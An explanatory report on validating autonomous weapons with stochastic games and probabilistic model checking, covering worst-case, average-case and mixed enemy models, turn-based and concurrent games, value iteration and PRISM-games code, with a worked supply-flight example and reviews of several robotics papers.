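# Stochastic games and probabilistic model checking for validating autonomous weapons against an unknown enemy

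## Worst-case, average-case and mixed models of an enemy

A stochastic game is a mathematical model in which two or more players choose actions and chance decides part of what follows. Probabilistic model checking automatically computes whether a probabilistic model meets a formally stated requirement, and with what probability. Together they can help validate an autonomous weapon, which means showing before it enters service that it will do its job. Ordinary testing does this badly when the job is to get past an enemy whose equipment the weapon's own side has been unable to examine.

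This report follows US defence policy in defining an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Officials need evidence of how the weapon will perform before they approve its software. Some of that evidence comes from ordinary engineering tests. Testers can measure a fuze's failure rate, or a sensor's range in rain, by repeating the trial until the estimates stabilise.

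The rest depends on the enemy, and repeating trials doesn't help much there. The enemy keeps the design of its air defences secret, so a test range can at best offer a captured example or an imitation, and a trial against an imitation measures performance only against that imitation. Even perfect knowledge would go out of date, because a radar's behaviour can change with a software update. Unlike the weather, the enemy will also study a new weapon once it appears and adjust to it.

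### What US policy requires

The central US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the military to put hardware and software through enough verification, validation and realistic testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, and did not mention countermeasures. In his annotations to the new text for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2023) called the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is probably also more realistic, since no test programme can ensure much about an opponent who adapts.

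The latest text of the directive to have surfaced dates from January 2023, but a newer one may have replaced it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask, among other things, what would offset the risks of a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed what it should contain in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

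In that text, approval depends on an assumed enemy. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ enough from the earlier ones to fall outside the old approval. The definition of "failure" covers jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as software errors, so a weapon that the enemy has fooled has failed even if every component worked. Once the weapon is in service, its owners must watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. For software changes after the first operational tests, the Department of Defense wants automated tools such as modelling and simulation "whenever feasible", and model checking would qualify as one of these tools.

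The directive contains no figure for "sufficient confidence" and no method for reaching it. The Department made its research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing new test methods and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive also leaves open what "expected" countermeasures are. They could be a list, every item of which the weapon must withstand, or a forecast, in which likely items count for more than unlikely ones. "Realistic and practicable" suggests a list with limits, where the enemy may do anything within its means. "Sufficient confidence" fits either reading. A small example shows how much the two readings can differ.

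### One aircraft, two routes

An unmanned supply aircraft has to reach a unit that is cut off. It can fly High or Low. Before the flight the enemy prepares its air defence against High or against Low, and it has the means for only one of the two. The chance that the supplies arrive depends on both decisions:

| | Enemy prepares against High | Enemy prepares against Low |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies High | 0.4 | 0.9 |
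| Aircraft flies Low | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The four numbers are invented, but they reflect physical causes. If the aircraft flies High into a defence prepared for High, it still gets through four times in ten, because sometimes cloud hides it, a sensor misses it, or a fuze fails. We assume for now that all four numbers are known.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover an unarmed aircraft, because it excludes unarmed platforms as well as mines and unguided munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which writes briefings for the US Congress. The directive would apply if the same aircraft were fitted with a warhead and a seeker that picks its own targets, even though the table could stay the same.

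A *strategy* is a rule for choosing a player's action in each situation, possibly by chance. In this small engagement each side acts once, so "fly High" is a complete strategy. Game theorists call it a *pure* strategy, and they call one that involves chance, such as "toss a coin, and fly High on heads", a *mixed* strategy. *Game Theory in defence applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2021), a review of military uses, treats a pure strategy as a mixed one in which a single action has probability 1.

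A *chance event* is one that neither side decides, such as whether a fuze works. An *enemy choice* is an event that the enemy decides, such as which route to prepare against. A modeller has to classify each uncertain event as one or the other, and the line between them is not always obvious. For example, a radar operator's lapse of attention is chance, but the decision to put a tired crew on the night shift is a choice.

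The *success probability* P(s, e) is the probability, over all the chance events, that the mission meets its requirement when the aircraft uses strategy s and the enemy uses strategy e. Flying High succeeds with probability 0.4 or 0.9, depending on the enemy's strategy, so giving a single figure requires an assumption about the enemy.

### Three ways to settle it

The strictest approach, a pure *worst-case* model, uses no probabilities. It allows every possible outcome, including those of chance events, and a strategy passes only if the mission succeeds in all of them. This is a sensible standard for a software property such as "the weapon never arms itself before release". But it does not help the planner choose a route for the supply flight, because both routes can fail on a clear day with a working fuze and are therefore rated "not guaranteed". Almost any system with physical parts will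 fail this test.

The *average-case* approach goes the other way and turns everything into probability. The analyst puts a probability distribution on the enemy's behaviour, called an *adversary prior*, and from then on the enemy is one more source of chance. Only one decision-maker is left, and the model becomes a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The best strategy is the one with the highest average

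Σ μ(e) · P(s, e), summed over the enemy's options e,

where μ(e) is the prior probability of option e. Suppose intelligence officers think that the enemy prepares against High with probability 0.1. Then:

- flying High scores 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85
- flying Low scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53

High wins easily, and it would go on winning for any prior that puts less than one half on the enemy preparing against High.

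If the enemy prepares against High one time in ten, regardless of what the aircraft has done before, about 85 per cent of the loads will arrive over many flights. The approval file would give the figure as 0.85, but when the enemy does prepare against High, the aircraft gets through with a probability of only 0.40. The enemy has good reason to prepare against High once it notices that the supplies always come in that way. The calculation leaves this out, because the prior stays at 0.1 however often the aircraft flies the same route. An analyst could add the enemy's learning to the MDP as further probabilities, but those would need justifying too.

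The third approach is the *mixed* model, and it is what makes a stochastic game useful here. Chance events keep their probabilities. The enemy's choices get none: the analyst lists what the enemy can do and assumes that it picks whatever is worst for the aircraft. For a given strategy s this produces a *floor*,

the minimum of P(s, e) over all enemy options e,

which is the lowest success probability the strategy has against any enemy behaviour in the model. High has a floor of 0.40 and Low a floor of 0.50. Among fixed routes, then, Low is the better choice, the reverse of the average-case answer. (An aircraft that picks its route at random, with the right odds, can raise the floor to 0.65.) Real engagements run over many steps, with sightings and manoeuvres in between, and nobody would solve them by hand; PRISM-games is the best-known program that does it by machine.

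The worst-case guarantee holds whether the enemy is clever, careless or lucky, so nobody has to predict which. But if the intelligence officers' estimate of 0.1 is right, flying Low delivers only 53 per cent of the loads, while High would have delivered 85 per cent. The people waiting for those supplies may reasonably object to losing about a third of the loads to guard against an enemy who never appears.

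The floor also covers only the enemy behaviours in the model. An enemy with a third option, such as jamming the aircraft's navigation on both routes, could push success below 0.50, even though the calculation was correct for the enemy in the model. The words "realistic and practicable" matter here, because somebody has to decide what the enemy is able to do. A mixed model's result depends on that decision much as an average-case result depends on the prior. An enemy's capabilities are usually easier to judge than its intentions because they leave more traces, but they are still secret.

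### Two papers from 2011

Researchers in robot control faced the same decision, and in 2011 two groups made it in opposite ways.

*Probabilistically Safe Vehicle Control in a Hostile Environment* (Cizelj, Ding and colleagues, 2011) plans a mission very like the supply flight. A vehicle, simulated as a helicopter, has to cross a city divided into regions, collect a load in one and deliver it to another while hostile forces move between regions. The paper uses an average-case model, whereas some earlier planners had treated a changing environment as the opponent in a game without probabilities and looked for strategies that succeed in every case. It models hostile movements as Poisson processes, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Every adversary leaves its region at the same fixed rate, independently of the others, whether or not the vehicle is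 near.

The vehicle itself does react to what it sees. It counts the adversaries in each region it enters, and while crossing it sees any that arrive or leave. It uses those sightings to revise its estimates for the neighbouring regions and can change course. All of this fits into an MDP, which had 1,079 states in the case study. A tool built on the model checker PRISM took about four minutes on a laptop to find the strategy with the highest probability of completing the mission.

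Cizelj and colleagues modelled the same city under two assumptions about how many adversaries each region held at the start. In case A, half of the ten contested regions had seven to nine adversaries and the other half had one to three. In case B, eight regions had two to four and the other two had four to six. The best achievable success probability was 0.141 in case A and 0.805 in case B, a difference they attributed to the assumed distributions. The expected total was 50 adversaries in case A and 34 in case B, so case B assumed about a third fewer adversaries as well as a different spread across the regions.

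The inputs also varied in quality. The paper estimates the risk from obstacles with a simulator that generated random maps, searched for a path through them and flew a model helicopter along it. It simply assumes the risk from adversaries, setting the probability of loss at 0.01n² in a region with n adversaries, which gives 0.09 for three and 0.64 for eight. The paper acknowledges that the effect of adversaries "is difficult to model" and leaves it to future work. It also assumes that the pick-up and drop-off regions contain no adversaries. That may be reasonable for patrols that know nothing of the mission, but a force that knew of it would presumably wait in those two regions.

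In December of the same year, Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues argued for the mixed model in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*. They wrote that when rational agents with competing aims influence a system, it is "no longer sufficient to simply model adversarial actions as random noise". They studied a reach-avoid problem, in which a system must reach a target set of states without leaving a safe set, and sought the highest probability of success under an opponent's worst behaviour.

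In the paper's example, a small quadrotor helicopter has to get into a hover above a moving ground vehicle. Actuator errors and flaws in the flight model are treated as normally distributed noise, but the opponent chooses the ground vehicle's acceleration at each step, up to 0.4 metres per second squared in either direction. The model is also deliberately pessimistic about information, since the opponent sees the quadrotor's current command before choosing each acceleration.

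The solution works backwards from the last of ten steps, each a tenth of a second long. For every combination of relative position and speed on a grid, the algorithm takes each possible roll command and each possible acceleration, and averages over the noise to get a probability of eventual success. It then keeps the lowest figure for each command, since the opponent will choose that one, and picks the command whose lowest figure is highest. Those results feed the same calculation one step earlier. At the end, every starting state has a number attached. From any state marked 0.8 or more, a quadrotor that follows the computed commands reaches the hover region safely within a second with a probability of at least 80 per cent, whatever the ground vehicle does. (That is for one horizontal direction; the authors treated the two separately.)

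This 80 per cent is a much stronger kind of result than the city mission's 0.805, because it is a minimum, provided that the noise follows the stated distribution and the ground vehicle cannot accelerate harder than 0.4. The 0.805 is an average over assumed hostile movements, and the probability could be far lower against other movements. The minimum is probably too pessimistic for a driver who has not noticed the quadrotor and has no reason to swerve in the most awkward direction ten times a second. It also took a lot of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities the model has to track.

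The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Kamgarpour and colleagues made their claim about opponents who pursue an aim of their own, and Cizelj and colleagues never said that their adversaries hunt the vehicle. The approaches differ on whether the other side's behaviour depends on what the system does, a factual question that model checking can't settle from inside the model. An enemy's behaviour nearly always depends on what a weapon does, at least after the first few uses, which is a good reason to start from a game model.

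Priors can still be useful. If an analyst knows that the enemy has prepared against Low in nine of the last ten weeks, a method that excludes this information will sometimes lose aircraft or loads for no benefit. But anyone who wants to bring the 0.1 back into the supply flight needs to explain how much of the guarantee the plan gives up if that number is wrong. They also need to explain what evidence, whether from intelligence, past engagements or expert judgement, justifies 0.1 rather than 0.3 or 0.6 for a choice that the enemy has not yet made and would like to keep secret.

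## Turn-based stochastic games and what their guarantees say

In a turn-based game, one player moves at a time and sees everything that has happened before. This is the easiest kind of stochastic game to solve, and it is enough to show what a guarantee against an unknown enemy means. The modeller must decide whether the enemy sees the aircraft's route before preparing its defence or the aircraft sees the preparation before picking a route. The supply flight's table leaves this order open, and the guarantee depends heavily on it.

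As Parker (2023) explains in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, a turn-based game consists of:

- a set of states, each describing the whole situation at one moment, divided into those where the system moves (S₁) and those where the enemy moves (S₂)
- a set of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′

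With more players, the modeller divides the states into more groups. Chance has no states of its own here because it acts through T after every move. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) uses separate chance states, which is an equivalent formulation. If the enemy has no states, the game is an MDP.

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, in a version where both players choose at the same time. In the early 1990s, Anne Condon worked out how hard the turn-based version is to solve. Software that could check such games against a formal requirement came about twenty years later.

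### How to read the guarantee

A model checker needs the requirement in a formal language. For stochastic games the usual one is rPATL, a logic for statements about what a group of players can achieve and with what probability. For the supply flight, the basic query is:

⟨⟨aircraft⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F delivered ]

F means "eventually", so "F delivered" is true of any flight that reaches a state labelled "delivered" at some point. "Pmax=?" means the highest achievable probability of such a flight. The double angle brackets contain the *coalition*, the players who work together to maximise this probability. All other players are treated as opponents who try to minimise it.

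An approval board might prefer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the aircraft can guarantee 0.6. In rPATL that is ⟨⟨aircraft⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [ F delivered ], and by Kwiatkowska's definition it is true if

there is a strategy σ₁ for the aircraft such that, for every strategy σ₂ of the enemy, the probability of reaching "delivered" under σ₁ and σ₂ is at least 0.6.

"There is a strategy" means that a single rule works against every enemy. The rule can depend on the whole history of the engagement, so the aircraft can react to what it sees, but it can't switch to another rule after learning which enemy it has met.

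A guarantee that holds "for every strategy" covers enemies who plan ahead, remember past moves, choose moves at random or make mistakes. It doesn't depend on how likely each strategy is, so a bizarre strategy counts as much as an obvious one.

Once both strategies are fixed, the outcome depends only on chance in the weather, sensors and fuzes, and the 0.6 is a probability over that chance. If the statement is true, at least six flights in ten succeed on average, whichever strategy the enemy uses. It does not mean that the aircraft beats six enemies out of ten. The highest probability of success that the aircraft can guarantee in this way is the *game value*.

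In a turn-based game with full information, the order of "there is" and "for every" doesn't matter, because the aircraft gains nothing by knowing the enemy's strategy in advance. Suppose the enemy's strategy is to wait for the aircraft to commit to a route and then prepare against that route. Knowing this doesn't help the aircraft escape it. The advantage depends on which side sees the other's move before choosing its own, and the model's states already include that.

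A weapon submitted for approval usually has its software already, so σ₁ is given and the evaluator only has to check it against every strategy of the enemy. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, call this task *verification* and the search for a good strategy *synthesis*. Verification computes the floor of the existing software, and synthesis computes the game value, which is the highest floor any software could have. An evaluator should want both. If the floor is well below the game value, better software would help. If the game value itself misses the requirement, no software can meet it, and the weapon needs better hardware or an easier mission.

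### Calculating the value

The standard method is *value iteration*. It gives every state s a number x and improves the numbers in rounds. Goal states have the value 1 throughout, and all other states start at 0. In round k, each of the other states gets a new number from the previous round's:

- where the system moves, xₖ(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)
- where the enemy moves, xₖ(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)

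The sum averages over chance, running over all states s′ that could come next. After k rounds, xₖ(s) is the success probability that the system can guarantee from s within k moves. As k grows, xₖ(s) approaches the game value.

Suppose that the enemy's radar picks up the aircraft early enough for the crews to prepare against whichever route it has taken. To give the method something to do, suppose also that there are two defended strips of land, one behind the other, and that the original table applies to each. The aircraft chooses a route, the enemy reacts, and if the aircraft survives, both do the same at the second strip. The rounds go as follows:

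| Round | Strip 2, enemy has seen High | Strip 2, enemy has seen Low | Strip 2, aircraft to choose | Strip 1, enemy has seen High | Strip 1, enemy has seen Low | Strip 1, aircraft to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

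In round 1, the enemy sees whether the aircraft has chosen High or Low and picks the response that gives it the lower probability of survival, which is 0.4 for High and 0.5 for Low. In round 2, the aircraft picks the higher of these, so the value of the game with one strip is 0.5. In round 3, the value of flying Low over the first of two strips is the 0.5 probability of surviving it multiplied by the 0.5 value of the remaining strip, which is 0.25. The values stop changing after round 4. The value of the game with two strips is 0.25, and the aircraft achieves it by flying Low both times. Software that always flew High would guarantee only a 0.16 probability of surviving both strips.

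If the order is reversed, the enemy moves first and a reconnaissance drone shows the aircraft where the defence is before the aircraft picks a route. Against a defence prepared for High, the aircraft flies Low and gets 0.8. Against one prepared for Low, it flies High and gets 0.9. The enemy therefore prepares for High, so the value is 0.8 for one strip and 0.64 for two.

Both versions have the same aircraft, defences and four probabilities, but one guarantees 0.50 and the other 0.80. A modeller who isn't sure of the order can safely let the enemy see more than it probably does, because giving the enemy extra information never raises the guarantee. The result may be too cautious, though. In the original story neither side saw the other's choice, and the right random mix of routes guarantees 0.65. A turn-based model can't produce that figure, because randomising doesn't help against an enemy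 who sees the chosen route.

### What the number takes for granted

The guarantee covers only the enemy actions that the modeller has listed. If the list leaves out jamming, and success under jamming is 0.3 on either route, the true value is 0.30 for one strip and 0.09 for two, but value iteration will still give 0.50 and 0.25. Listing an action that the enemy doesn't have is a safer mistake, because it can lower the computed value but can't raise it. A cautious modeller will therefore include doubtful actions and accept that the value may be too low.

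The chance probabilities also have to be right, and small errors build up over a long mission. If the 0.5 for flying Low into a prepared defence is really 0.45, the value falls by a tenth with one strip and by almost a fifth with two. Later models replace exact probabilities with ranges. Treating something the enemy can influence as chance is a worse error. A crew's reaction time may look random and stable in the data until its commander orders a higher state of alert.

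Finally, both players see the full state at every moment. This makes the guarantee more cautious where it helps the enemy, but can make it worthless where it helps the aircraft, because the 0.80 holds only if the reconnaissance is always correct. A decoy battery that fools the drone can send the aircraft down the defended route. In 2016, Kwiatkowska listed partial information among the unsolved problems for practical tools. Parker still found in 2023 that researchers had done much less work on the problem of partial information for stochastic games than for MDPs.

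### How hard the games are to solve

For an MDP, a computer can find the best probability of reaching a goal in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for turn-based games. The problem of deciding whether a game's value reaches a given threshold is in both NP and co-NP, which roughly means that every "yes" answer (NP) and every "no" answer (co-NP) has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

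In a turn-based stochastic game, a strategy can serve as proof of what a player can guarantee. Both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and *memoryless*, meaning that they specify a single action for each state regardless of how the game got there, so they are short enough to write down. Someone who claims that the aircraft can guarantee 0.6 can provide the aircraft's strategy as proof. Once that strategy is fixed, only the enemy has choices left, so the game becomes an MDP and a checker can quickly compute the worst the enemy can do. An enemy strategy can be checked in the same way to disprove the claim. This could be useful in an approval process, because a reviewer who doesn't trust the program that solved the game can check its answer with a different, simpler program.

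Value iteration isn't a polynomial-time method either, but Parker describes it as effective and scalable in practice. Each round needs only sums and comparisons. Even for MDPs, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that most tools use value iteration instead because it is faster and handles larger models.

The weak point of value iteration is deciding when to stop it. If a game contains loops, the numbers may approach the true value without ever reaching it, so the usual rule is to stop once no number changes by more than a small threshold. Suppose an aircraft circles outside a defended area, and each minute it has a 0.1 per cent chance of slipping through and a 0.1 per cent chance of being shot down. Its true probability of getting through is 0.50, but even with a threshold of 0.0001, the computation stops at about 0.45.

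For a success probability this error is conservative, because the computed values rise from zero and stop below the true value. But the aircraft's probability of being shot down is also 0.50, and the same computation would give 0.45 for that too, which understates the danger. Newer variants avoid the problem by bounding the true value from both sides, and anyone who uses these figures to approve a weapon should require one of them.

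### PRISM-games

PRISM-games is an extension of PRISM, the model checker behind the city mission of 2011. Its users describe a game in a small programming language. The one-strip supply flight, with an enemy who sees the route, takes about a dozen lines:

```
smg
player aircraft [high], [low], [done] endplayer
player enemy [guardHigh], [guardLow] endplayer

module flight
  s : [0..4] init 0; // 1 High, 2 Low, 3 delivered, 4 lost
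  [high] s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [low]  s=0 -> (s'=2);
  [guardHigh] s=1 -> 0.4:(s'=3) + 0.6:(s'=4);
  [guardLow]  s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=3) + 0.1:(s'=4);
  [guardHigh] s=2 -> 0.8:(s'=3) + 0.2:(s'=4);
  [guardLow]  s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.5:(s'=4);
  [done] s>=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

Each line in the module gives an action, the states in which a player can take it, and what happens next. Chance decides between outcomes joined by a plus sign on one line. When several lines apply in the same state, a player chooses between them, and the "player" lines at the top specify which player. A reviewer can therefore read the model line by line to see which uncertainties the modeller treated as chance and which as the enemy's choices.

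Real requirements usually involve more than reaching a goal. The language can also express expected quantities, such as time or fuel use, and combinations of requirements that one strategy must meet together, such as a high chance of reaching the target area and a low chance of straying into a protected zone. Combinations are harder to handle because, as Kwiatkowska notes, an optimal strategy may not exist or may need unlimited memory, so the tool computes approximations.

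PRISM-games was first released in February 2012. It supports turn-based games, concurrent games, and turn-based games with real-time clocks. Version 3.0 added concurrent games in 2020. Version 3.2, released in November 2023, added *symbolic* checking of turn-based games, which stores large sets of states in compressed form instead of one by one. The latest release in PRISM's news list is 3.2.2, from January 2026. The software is free and open source, so a defence ministry or an outside reviewer could inspect the solver.

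Several other tools, including EPMC, handle turn-based games. Parker notes that they share PRISM-games's modelling language, so a second team could run the same model through a different program. Storm, another well-known probabilistic model checker, could at first read and build games but not check them, according to an entry on its *Releases* page.

Applications so far include computer security, power networks and driving. In a model of a car crossing a city, statistics for each road determine how likely a hazard is, and the hazard then acts as an opponent. An air-defence model could likewise use data on where batteries tend to be, with no assumption about what they do once the aircraft arrives. Kwiatkowska also wrote in 2016 that tools for stochastic games were at an early stage and needed substantial work before industry could rely on them. They have improved since, but Parker still counted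 scale among the main obstacles in 2023. He added that the strategies these tools compute tend to lack any structure that a person can follow, which would be a problem for an official who has to take responsibility for approving one.

### A drone with an unpredictable operator

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) solved one drone surveillance mission both ways, treating the human operator's behaviour first as chance and then as an opponent's choices, even though the operator works with the drone. The drone flies over a road network with six waypoints, w1 to w6. Its software does most of the piloting, while the operator steers the camera from the ground and orders another pass if the pictures are poor. At three of the waypoints, the operator may also pick the next road. Some stretches of road lie in restricted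 zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

The first model assigns fixed probabilities to everything the operator does, including the choice of road. A picture turns out well with probability 0.9 when the workload is low and 0.8 when it is high, and these figures drop by 30 per cent once the operator is tired. Each extra pass takes 10 time units and each stretch of road takes 60. The fastest plan for visiting w1, w2 and w6 took about 400 time units on average, with 0.75 expected visits to restricted zones. A plan that avoided the zones needed at least 1,040 time units.

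Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they used "fictional numbers" in line with general findings about human performance. They varied the operator's accuracy, fatigue and probabilities of choosing each road. The road probabilities affected the results most, and they are also the hardest of the three to measure because they depend on the map and the operator's goal.

The second model dropped the road probabilities and let the operator choose freely, but still left picture quality to chance. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, which publishes the code of both models, explains that a probability distribution over roads may be difficult to obtain and enforce. When the operator made every choice at the three waypoints, the expected mission time rose to about 3,500 time units, nearly nine times the earlier figure.

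The drone and the roads are the same in both models, so most of the gap comes from how each models the operator's choices. Only one of the three roads out of w6 leads directly to w2. In the first model, that road has a nonzero probability, so the operator takes it some of the time. In the second, the drone's plan has to work even if the operator never takes it, though no real operator would be so obstructive.

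If anything, 3,500 looks too low. On the published map, one road out of w6 leads only to w5 or back to w6, and at w5 the operator can order the drone onto the same road again. An operator who kept doing this would prevent the drone from ever reaching w2, and could similarly trap a drone that visited w2 first, so the worst-case expected time should be infinite. Feng and colleagues warn that an operator with complete power could keep the drone circling for ever, so it is safest to read the 3,500 as "very much longer".

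To rule out such behaviour, they added a *delegation probability*, the chance that the operator leaves the next choice of road to the software. When the operator delegated at least four in ten choices, the worst-case expected time fell back to roughly 300 to 500 units. They argue that this probability is easier to estimate than a full set of road choices, because it doesn't depend on the map and can be estimated from training records. The equivalent for an enemy would be the probability that it fails to react to the aircraft. Including it would improve the supply flight's guarantee in the same way, but the enemy's training records aren't available, and the enemy has a strong incentive to react more often once it knows to expect the aircraft.

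Feng and colleagues also suggest using the game to decide what data to collect. The analyst finds the operator behaviour that lowers the result, checks whether real operators behave like that, and narrows the model if they don't. This method also applies quite well to an enemy. In the supply flight, the defence holds the value at 0.50 by preparing against Low after seeing the aircraft fly Low. It is therefore most useful for intelligence officers to find out whether the defence can switch that quickly. That depends on its radars and launchers, so they don't have to predict what the enemy will decide.

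## Simultaneous moves and randomised tactics

In the original story of the supply flight, neither side sees the other's choice, so neither turn-based value, 0.50 or 0.80, applies. The story fits a *concurrent game*, in which both players see the current state and each chooses an action without seeing the other's current choice. The transition function becomes T(s, a, b, s′), the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the system plays a and the enemy plays b. A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one player has a real choice in each state.

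Moves count as simultaneous when each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they act at different times. If the enemy moves its launchers on Monday and the aircraft takes off on Tuesday, the game is still concurrent as long as the aircraft's side hasn't found out where the launchers went and the enemy can't move them again once it sees the aircraft. A concurrent model suits opponents who have to commit before they know what the other will do, such as a radio operator choosing a frequency while a jammer chooses one to block. It suits a slow aircraft in full view of a long-range radar much less well, because the enemy can see what the aircraft does before responding.

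### Solving the supply flight

Suppose the aircraft flies High with probability p and Low otherwise. Its success probability is then:

- 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p if the enemy has prepared against High
- 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p if the enemy has prepared against Low

Flying High more often improves the result against a defence prepared for Low and worsens it against one prepared for High. The worst-case result is therefore highest where the two lines cross, at p = 3/8, where both equal 0.65.

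The enemy can do the same calculation. If it prepares against High with probability q, flying High succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.5q and flying Low with probability 0.5 + 0.3q. At q = 1/2 both are 0.65, so no route or mix of routes does better. The highest success probability the aircraft can guarantee and the lowest limit the enemy can impose are both 0.65, which is the game value. In his minimax theorem of 1928, John von Neumann proved that these two figures are always equal in one-shot games of this kind, provided that both sides may randomise.

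The 3/8 follows from the four success probabilities alone, with no assumption about how often the enemy prepares against either route. With this mix, the aircraft's chance of success is exactly 0.65 whatever the enemy does. The drawback is that the aircraft can't take advantage of a careless enemy. Against one who always prepares against Low, it still has a 0.65 chance, whereas always flying High would give it 0.9.

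In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) use a snowball fight to show what randomising adds. In each round, one player throws at the left or right window while the other stands behind one of them. For any fixed sequence of throws, some sequence of positions avoids them all, so no deterministic strategy guarantees a hit. A thrower who picks the window by coin toss each round hits with probability 1/2 per round whatever the target does, and so eventually hits with probability 1.

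The guarantee fails if the enemy can predict the random choice of route. Suppose the enemy learns the route in time on a fraction l of the flights, through a spy, an intercepted message or a guessed random seed. On those flights the enemy prepares against the chosen route, and the probability of success falls to 3/8 × 0.4 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.4625. The mixed strategy therefore guarantees an overall success probability of only 0.65 − 0.1875l. If the enemy always learned the route, the aircraft would do better to fly Low every time, which succeeds with probability 0.50. But the mixed strategy is better as long as the enemy learns the route on fewer than four flights in five.

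A reviewer therefore has to examine the weapon's source of randomness as well as its probabilities. A timetable with three High flights in every eight has the right proportions, but it gives no protection once the enemy has worked it out. Ordinary pseudo-random software has a similar weakness, since anyone who has its starting seed can reproduce its sequence.

### A small game in every state

Value iteration for turn-based games takes a maximum where the system moves and a minimum where the enemy moves. In a concurrent game neither will do, because each player's best action depends on a choice it can't see. Instead, the algorithm fills in a matrix for every state s that is not a goal, with one row for each system action a and one column for each enemy action b:

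z(a, b) = Σ T(s, a, b, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′

The new number xₖ(s) is the value of this matrix game. With two actions on each side, the crossing-lines argument is usually enough to find it. For larger matrices the algorithm solves a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem for which fast standard software exists:

maximise v, subject to Σ p(a) · z(a, b) ≥ v for every enemy action b,

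where the probabilities p(a) are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution contains both the value v and the mix p that guarantees it.

In the flight over two defended strips, with hidden choices at each, the second strip has a value of 0.65. Surviving the first strip is therefore worth 0.65 rather than 1, so its matrix is the original table multiplied by 0.65, with entries of 0.26, 0.585, 0.52 and 0.325. The value of this matrix is 0.4225, compared with 0.25 when the enemy sees each route first and 0.64 when the aircraft sees each defence first.

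In the PRISM-games language, the lines that describe the outcomes now carry one action from each player:

```
[high,guardHigh] s=0 -> 0.4:(s'=3) + 0.6:(s'=4);
[high,guardLow]  s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=3) + 0.1:(s'=4);
[low,guardHigh]  s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=3) + 0.2:(s'=4);
[low,guardLow]   s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.5:(s'=4);
```

The states in which the enemy had already seen High or Low have gone.

### Hide or run

Concurrent games have a peculiarity that turn-based games lack, and de Alfaro and colleagues show it with another snowball fight. A player is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. The opponent has a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs, while the opponent waits or throws:

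| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs | wet, game lost | home, game won |
| Player hides | snowball gone, game won | another round |

A drone waiting behind a ridge for a chance to pass a crew with one missile left is in much the same position.

Suppose the player runs with a small probability e in every round. If the opponent never throws, the player eventually gets home. If the opponent throws in some round, the snowball hits only if the player runs in that round, which happens with probability e. So the player wins with probability at least 1 − e. By making e smaller, the player can guarantee any winning probability below 1, so the value of the game is 1.

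But no strategy guarantees 1 itself. A player who never runs never gets home if the opponent keeps waiting, and a player who might run in some round might be hit by the snowball in that round. The value of a concurrent game is therefore the highest probability that the system can guarantee or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. The player who has to prevent the other from reaching a target always has an optimal strategy, so this problem affects only the player who has to reach it.

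The value of 1 also does not account for how long the player may have to wait. With e = 0.001 and an opponent who never throws, the player waits a thousand rounds on average, and a real drone would run out of fuel. The timing of moves in the model matters even more. If the crew can see the drone break cover and still fire in time, the game is turn-based and its value is 0, because the crew waits for the drone to run.

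Value iteration shows how the figure depends on the time available. Let x be the current number for the hiding state, starting from 0. If the player runs with probability p, the chance of winning is 1 − p when the opponent throws and p + (1 − p)x when the opponent waits. Setting the two equal gives p = (1 − x)/(2 − x), and the value of the matrix is

xₖ₊₁ = 1/(2 − xₖ).

Starting from x₀ = 0, this produces 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or k/(k + 1) after k rounds.

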